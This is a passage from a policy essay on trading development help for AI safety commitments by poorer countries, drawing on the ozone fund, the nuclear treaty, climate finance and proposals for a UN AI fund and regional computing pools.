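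Only five developing countries signed, which is too few to show whether invitations, alliances, leaders' interest or trust in the promise about access mattered. Even if each factor is a simple yes or no, there are 16 possible combinations. With so few signatories, it is also easy to find meaningless patterns. For example, Kazakhstan and South Africa both signed and both gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s, which could suggest that countries with a history of disarmament are more willing to control dangerous technology. But Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons in the same decade and did not sign at the launch.

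Signing also has few drawbacks. The Call imposes no binding duties, as Perspektif notes, and Kenya has no large AI developer that mandatory testing would slow down. Signing might annoy the American government, which opposes global governance of AI, but the United States does not seem to have punished any country for it.

Not signing also takes little effort, so it is no stronger evidence of a government's position than signing is. The second demand would be a better test because signatories would have to report serious AI failures in their own hospitals or banks. They would have to admit these failures publicly and pay people to investigate them. If Kenya and South Africa did this and Nigeria did not, that difference would be much stronger evidence than their signatures are now.

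## Exchanging development help for safety commitments

Reporting AI failures properly would cost Kenya and South Africa money, and richer countries could offer to pay for it. In a larger version of this bargain, the countries where frontier developers are based would give poorer ones money, computing power, access to models, training or votes on the rules. In return, the poorer countries would test AI systems, report failures, stop criminals from using data centres on their territory and support limits on the most dangerous models. Researchers call the richer countries' side of this exchange benefit-sharing, which means giving countries without frontier AI a defined share of its gains.

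### How the bargain would work

Suppose a government joins such a scheme. It opens an office to collect reports of serious AI failures from hospitals and banks, tests AI systems in the national language before ministries buy them, and requires data centres to check who rents large amounts of compute. It also agrees to support an international limit on models that fail certain tests. In return, it receives help in yearly instalments.

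A joint body checks the government's work each year. Its board would need members from both sides, because poorer countries would distrust inspectors who answered only to the donors. The government loses the next instalment if it stops doing the work, and is released from its duties if the donors stop paying.

Some commitments are much easier to check than others. Inspectors can repeat a language test, and anyone can see how a country votes. Incident reports are harder to verify, because a country that reports no failures may have had none or may not have looked. Inspectors could compare the reports with developers' own records, if the developers agreed to share them.

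The benefits also differ in how easily donors can reserve them for members, and in what happens after a default.

| Benefit | Can donors reserve it for members? | After a member defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Later instalments stop |
| Time on shared computers | Yes, but others can rent | The operator closes the account |
| Access to closed models | Partly, since most are on sale | The developer can end it, which may hurt patients and pupils |
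| Training | Mostly | Nobody can take it back |
| Votes on the rules | Yes | Members can suspend them |
| Open-weight models | No | Nobody can take them back |

Votes cost donors no money, and Barbados and the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked for them at the UN. But frontier states may find votes harder to give than cash, because other countries could then outvote them.

### When joining pays

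In the earlier example, 50 countries with $100 billion economies could each spend $20 million on testing frontier models. Each nets $30 million if all contribute, but a country that leaves the work to the other 49 nets $49 million. It will therefore join only if members receive something extra worth more than $19 million.

That figure is the $20 million contribution less the $1 million of protection it buys for the country itself, so it is the same however many others join. A government would not have to trust the other 49. It would have to trust the donors, and the benefit would have to be one it couldn't get outside:

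chance that donors deliver × value of what only members get > $19 million

The table applies this to a benefit worth $25 million, assuming that the other 49 countries contribute.

| Terms of the $25 million benefit | Net gain from joining | Net gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Only members get it, and delivery is certain | $55 million | $49 million |
| Only members get it, with a 60% chance of delivery | $45 million | $49 million |
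| Outsiders get $10 million of it anyway | $55 million | $59 million |
| Outsiders get all of it | $55 million | $74 million |

Joining is the better choice only on the terms in the first row. With this benefit, joining is worthwhile only if the government thinks delivery is at least 76% likely. A rival supplier reduces the advantage of joining in the same way as a leak to outsiders. If China gave the country $10 million of similar help without safety conditions, joining would bring only $15 million more in benefits than staying out.

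The timing of payment also matters, because a country that received the whole $25 million in advance and then skipped its contribution would end up $19 million ahead of an honest member. Paying after each year's checks removes that temptation, but a poor government may not have the cash to start. Small advances followed by larger payments would be a reasonable compromise.

The donors also have to gain. Fifty benefits of $25 million each cost $1.25 billion. A $20 trillion economy would get about $10 billion of protection from the whole programme, so it could pay the entire bill and still be far better off. But it could instead do the same testing at home for $1 billion. Buying commitments from poorer countries therefore makes sense mainly for things rich countries can't do themselves, such as finding out how a model fails in a Hausa-speaking clinic or who is renting a data centre in Malaysia.

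Many of those things also cost less. If a reporting office cost $3 million and reduced the risk by the same one in a million, a benefit of just over $2 million would be enough to persuade the country to join.

### The ozone fund

The most successful bargain of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Article 5 gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out, because switching to other chemicals would cost their factories money and rich countries had caused most of the damage.

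In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. If a refrigerator factory needed new equipment to stop using CFCs, the fund paid only the extra cost. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Developing and developed countries each have seven seats on the fund's executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority in each group. Donors had paid in more than $4.5 billion by 2023. Every UN member has joined the Protocol, and the parties have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. A 2012 evaluation by the consultancy ICF was broadly favourable about the fund's results and efficiency.

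The fund raised the gain from joining, but it wasn't the only reason countries joined. Article 4 reduced the gain from staying out by banning trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and the economist Scott Barrett has argued that this threat was essential to getting countries to join. Substitutes also became cheaper. Since developing countries faced the trade ban and the offer of money at about the same time, it is hard to say how many would have joined for the money alone.

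Outside measurement also mattered, because countries' own reports missed a rise in emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam. Countries report their production and use each year, and by 2010 they were reporting almost no new CFC-11. In 2018, air measurements showed that emissions had been rising since about 2012, and a later study traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

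### Peaceful nuclear technology

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. About 190 states have joined.

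The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no amount of help and creates no fund for it. In 1974 India, which had never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on export restrictions among its own members. Since then, many developing countries have complained at treaty conferences that suppliers are limiting a right the treaty promised them. The suppliers can reply that Article IV protects only peaceful use, and that enriching uranium for a power station takes much the same equipment as enriching it for a bomb.

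In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction. This gave a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty access to civilian nuclear trade, which treaty members had accepted inspections to get. The exemption had strategic reasons, but it made treaty membership look less valuable.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Some may have sought help because they already wanted a bomb, so the help may explain less than the correlation suggests. Even so, most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise not to build weapons, and inspections have made cheating harder. The treaty has been much less successful at getting members to share civilian nuclear technology.

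### Late climate money

The 1992 UN climate convention gave rich countries heavier duties than poor ones, on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Article 4.7 makes the bargain unusually explicit by stating that how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on how far rich countries provide money and technology.

In 2009 rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. The OECD counted $83 billion in 2020 and found that donors first passed the target in 2022. Most of the public money was loans. Oxfam, which counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, put the true value for 2022 at $35 billion at most. Donors and recipients had agreed on the $100 billion figure without agreeing on what counted towards it.

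Elections also make promised aid less certain. The United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2014 and had paid $1 billion by the time President Trump took office in 2017. It paid nothing more until 2023. A developing country that had planned around the full pledge would have risked a serious funding shortfall.

The convention also fixed its list of donors in 1992, so countries that have since become rich, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, have no duty to pay. An AI agreement should review its list every few years, or its members will have the same argument about China.

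Countries have already brought AI into the climate talks on similar terms. Signatories of COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* recognised that developing countries need finance, data and computing capacity to use AI against climate change. But the pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations to provide them.

### Where AI is different

AI is easier to misuse than the chemicals that replace CFCs in refrigerators. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair them or help someone else break in. Nuclear technology can also be used for good or harm, but far more people have an ordinary use for AI, and software is much easier to copy than uranium.

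AI also changes too fast for a ten-year grace period. CFCs were the same chemicals in 2010 as in 1987, whereas GPT-4 went from the frontier to far behind it in about three years. A grace period could still work for national rules on lending or recruitment software, but it would be dangerous for frontier models because a developer could move its work to an exempt country. Something similar happened in the 1990s, when smugglers brought CFCs into the United States from countries that could still make them.

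Governments can't easily promise things that companies own. Private companies made CFCs too, but a factory could buy the replacement technology once and keep it, while an AI developer can change its prices, models and terms every few months. Zeng and colleagues propose controlled transfers of compute, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries, and cite the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property as a model. Article 66.2 of that agreement requires rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, which have long complained that little has arrived. Governments can also buy access for poorer countries or make sharing a condition of public contracts.

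The final difference is that the ozone fund could count tonnes of CFCs, while AI safety has no comparable unit. An agreement would have to pay for specific tasks, such as completing a test or investigating an incident, with no guarantee that these would reduce the risk.

### The proposed Global Fund

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes how it might work. Governments and foundations would contribute voluntarily, and the fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. It would first help the countries with the least AI capacity, aiming to give them a national strategy and a minimum of skills, compute, data and models within two to four years.

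Most of these countries would come from the 92 UN members that are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided its money equally among all 92, each would receive about $11 million to $33 million. A fund of about $1.75 billion would give each country the $19 million in the example, so the largest version would be big enough to influence a decision like the one described there. It would still be small by the standards of global health. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, or nearly $3 billion in an average year.

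Countries would qualify for the UN's AI fund by need, not by making safety commitments, and later grants could depend on milestones in building capacity. A government could reach those milestones without ever reporting an AI failure. The fund would still help safety indirectly, because 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, and a country with trained officials can test systems and apply international standards. Adding an incident-reporting office to the milestones would link funding to safety at little cost.

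The fund's other weakness is that all contributions are voluntary. The UN report suggests that large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. On $1 trillion of transactions, that would raise $100 million to $500 million a year, but the companies could stop whenever they liked.

Vaccine bonds, which the report also describes, better address doubts about whether donors will deliver. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and the vaccine alliance Gavi gets the money at once. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years it used them. If donors raised AI funding this way, recipients would have the money before the next election in a donor country.

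In July 2026, five months after asking in New Delhi for $3 billion, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a separate UN-supported training network. On 23 November, allAfrica still described the fund as a proposal and mentioned no pledges. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find donors.

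Other money may arrive sooner. In October 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme met in Abidjan to move their "AI 10 Billion Initiative" from launch to delivery (UNDP, 2026). *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, has proposed a separate $10 billion fund for Africa as part of a $50 billion plan. The UN report warns that several earlier announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. If these funds do pay out without requiring safety commitments, they will help development but make a safety bargain less attractive.

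### Regional computing pools

At the Bridgetown summit in November, participants proposed that governments, businesses and foundations give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. Xinhua's account of the proposal gives no budget or date.

A pool's operator can easily reserve it for members by controlling who gets an account. The harder problem is that countries can already rent chips. Suppose ten countries share 1,000 chips equally, and a similar chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent. Each country's 100 chips would save it about $2.2 million a year in rent if it used them constantly, or $11 million over five years. That is well short of $19 million, and the saving would be smaller if the chips sat idle for lack of trained users.

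A regional computing pool has advantages over renting that prices don't reflect. Members would have some protection if a foreign supplier cut them off, and researchers could test models on medical records that can't legally be sent abroad. But the other members would depend on whichever country hosted the machines, and the region might need American export licences to buy them. Running 1,000 modern chips also takes an uninterrupted supply of one to two megawatts of electricity.

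The UN scientific panel's brief on capacity-building gives a reason to fund data and rented compute before buying machines. Data gets the least investment although it has the highest reuse value, Xinhua reported, and rented compute can be enough to adapt an open model. A collection of medical questions in Amharic would remain useful after today's chips were obsolete, and a ministry could use it to improve a chatbot and test its safety. The Caribbean or West Africa might do better to start with shared data and credits for renting compute, and buy machines once there were enough users to keep them busy.

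### Benefit-sharing proposals from researchers

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. It would pool money from its members and from development programmes, and work with frontier companies and local organisations. Pooling deals quite well with the private ownership of AI systems, because a large buyer can negotiate a price and terms that a single health ministry could not. The paper also suggests, more tentatively, that legitimate access through such a body might ease competition between states.

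*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional safety treaty, treats benefit-sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. It also cites a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues, in work for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that sharing may appeal to leading states that want more of the world market. This motive makes an offer more likely but weakens it as an incentive, because if American companies want customers in Kenya anyway, Kenya can expect cheap access to AI without making any safety commitments.

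Another proposal in that paper would certify states that regulate AI adequately. To stay certified, states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban and would make membership much more valuable. It would also be harsh on countries that wanted to comply but lacked the staff to regulate AI, and would confirm Pakistan's fears about gatekeeping. The ozone treaty combined its ban with money and extra time to comply. A certification scheme without both would probably drive poorer countries towards open-weight models and suppliers that ignored certification.

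### Dangerous capabilities, dependence and empty signatures

Sharing AI can spread the abilities that safety rules are meant to contain. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds that openness widens access but also creates more opportunities for misuse and makes it less clear who is accountable. The risk depends on what donors share. A regional pool of 1,000 chips adds little danger, because a criminal can already rent enough compute to remove an open model's safeguards. Handing over a frontier model's weights would be far riskier. For the most capable models, supervised access through the developer is safer.

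Supervised access makes the recipient more dependent, however. Donors prefer benefits they can withdraw if the recipient breaks its commitments, while recipients want benefits they can keep. The two sides could agree that a breach would stop new money and suspend voting rights but would not cut off services that hospitals already use. This would weaken the penalty, but a donor shouldn't carry out a threat to endanger patients anyway.

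Many developing countries also reject the idea that they should have to earn help. In its statement to the UN Dialogue, the South Centre asked for the Global Fund and compulsory technology transfer but offered no safety commitments in exchange. Donors could avoid some of this dispute by giving basic training and data to everyone and attaching conditions only to larger sums. In the example, the basic help would not persuade a country to join, but it would help the country keep its promises if it joined.

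The last danger is that donors pay for signatures and get little else. Governments use aid to buy diplomatic support. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by an average of 59% while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A frontier state that wanted many signatories for its summit could easily offer chips to get them.

Payment by results is the usual remedy, but it depends on choosing the right result. Ministries would send in trivial incident reports if donors paid for each one, and would hide serious incidents if donors rewarded low counts. Donors would do better to pay for a working office and then check a sample of hospitals and banks for failures that the office had missed. The weakest governments would still fail some of these checks, and losing the money would leave them less able to pass the next ones. The ozone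 treaty's compliance procedure lists assistance among the possible responses when a country fails to comply, alongside cautions and suspended privileges. An AI agreement would need the same range of responses, because a country with two trained officials may miss a deadline without intending to cheat.
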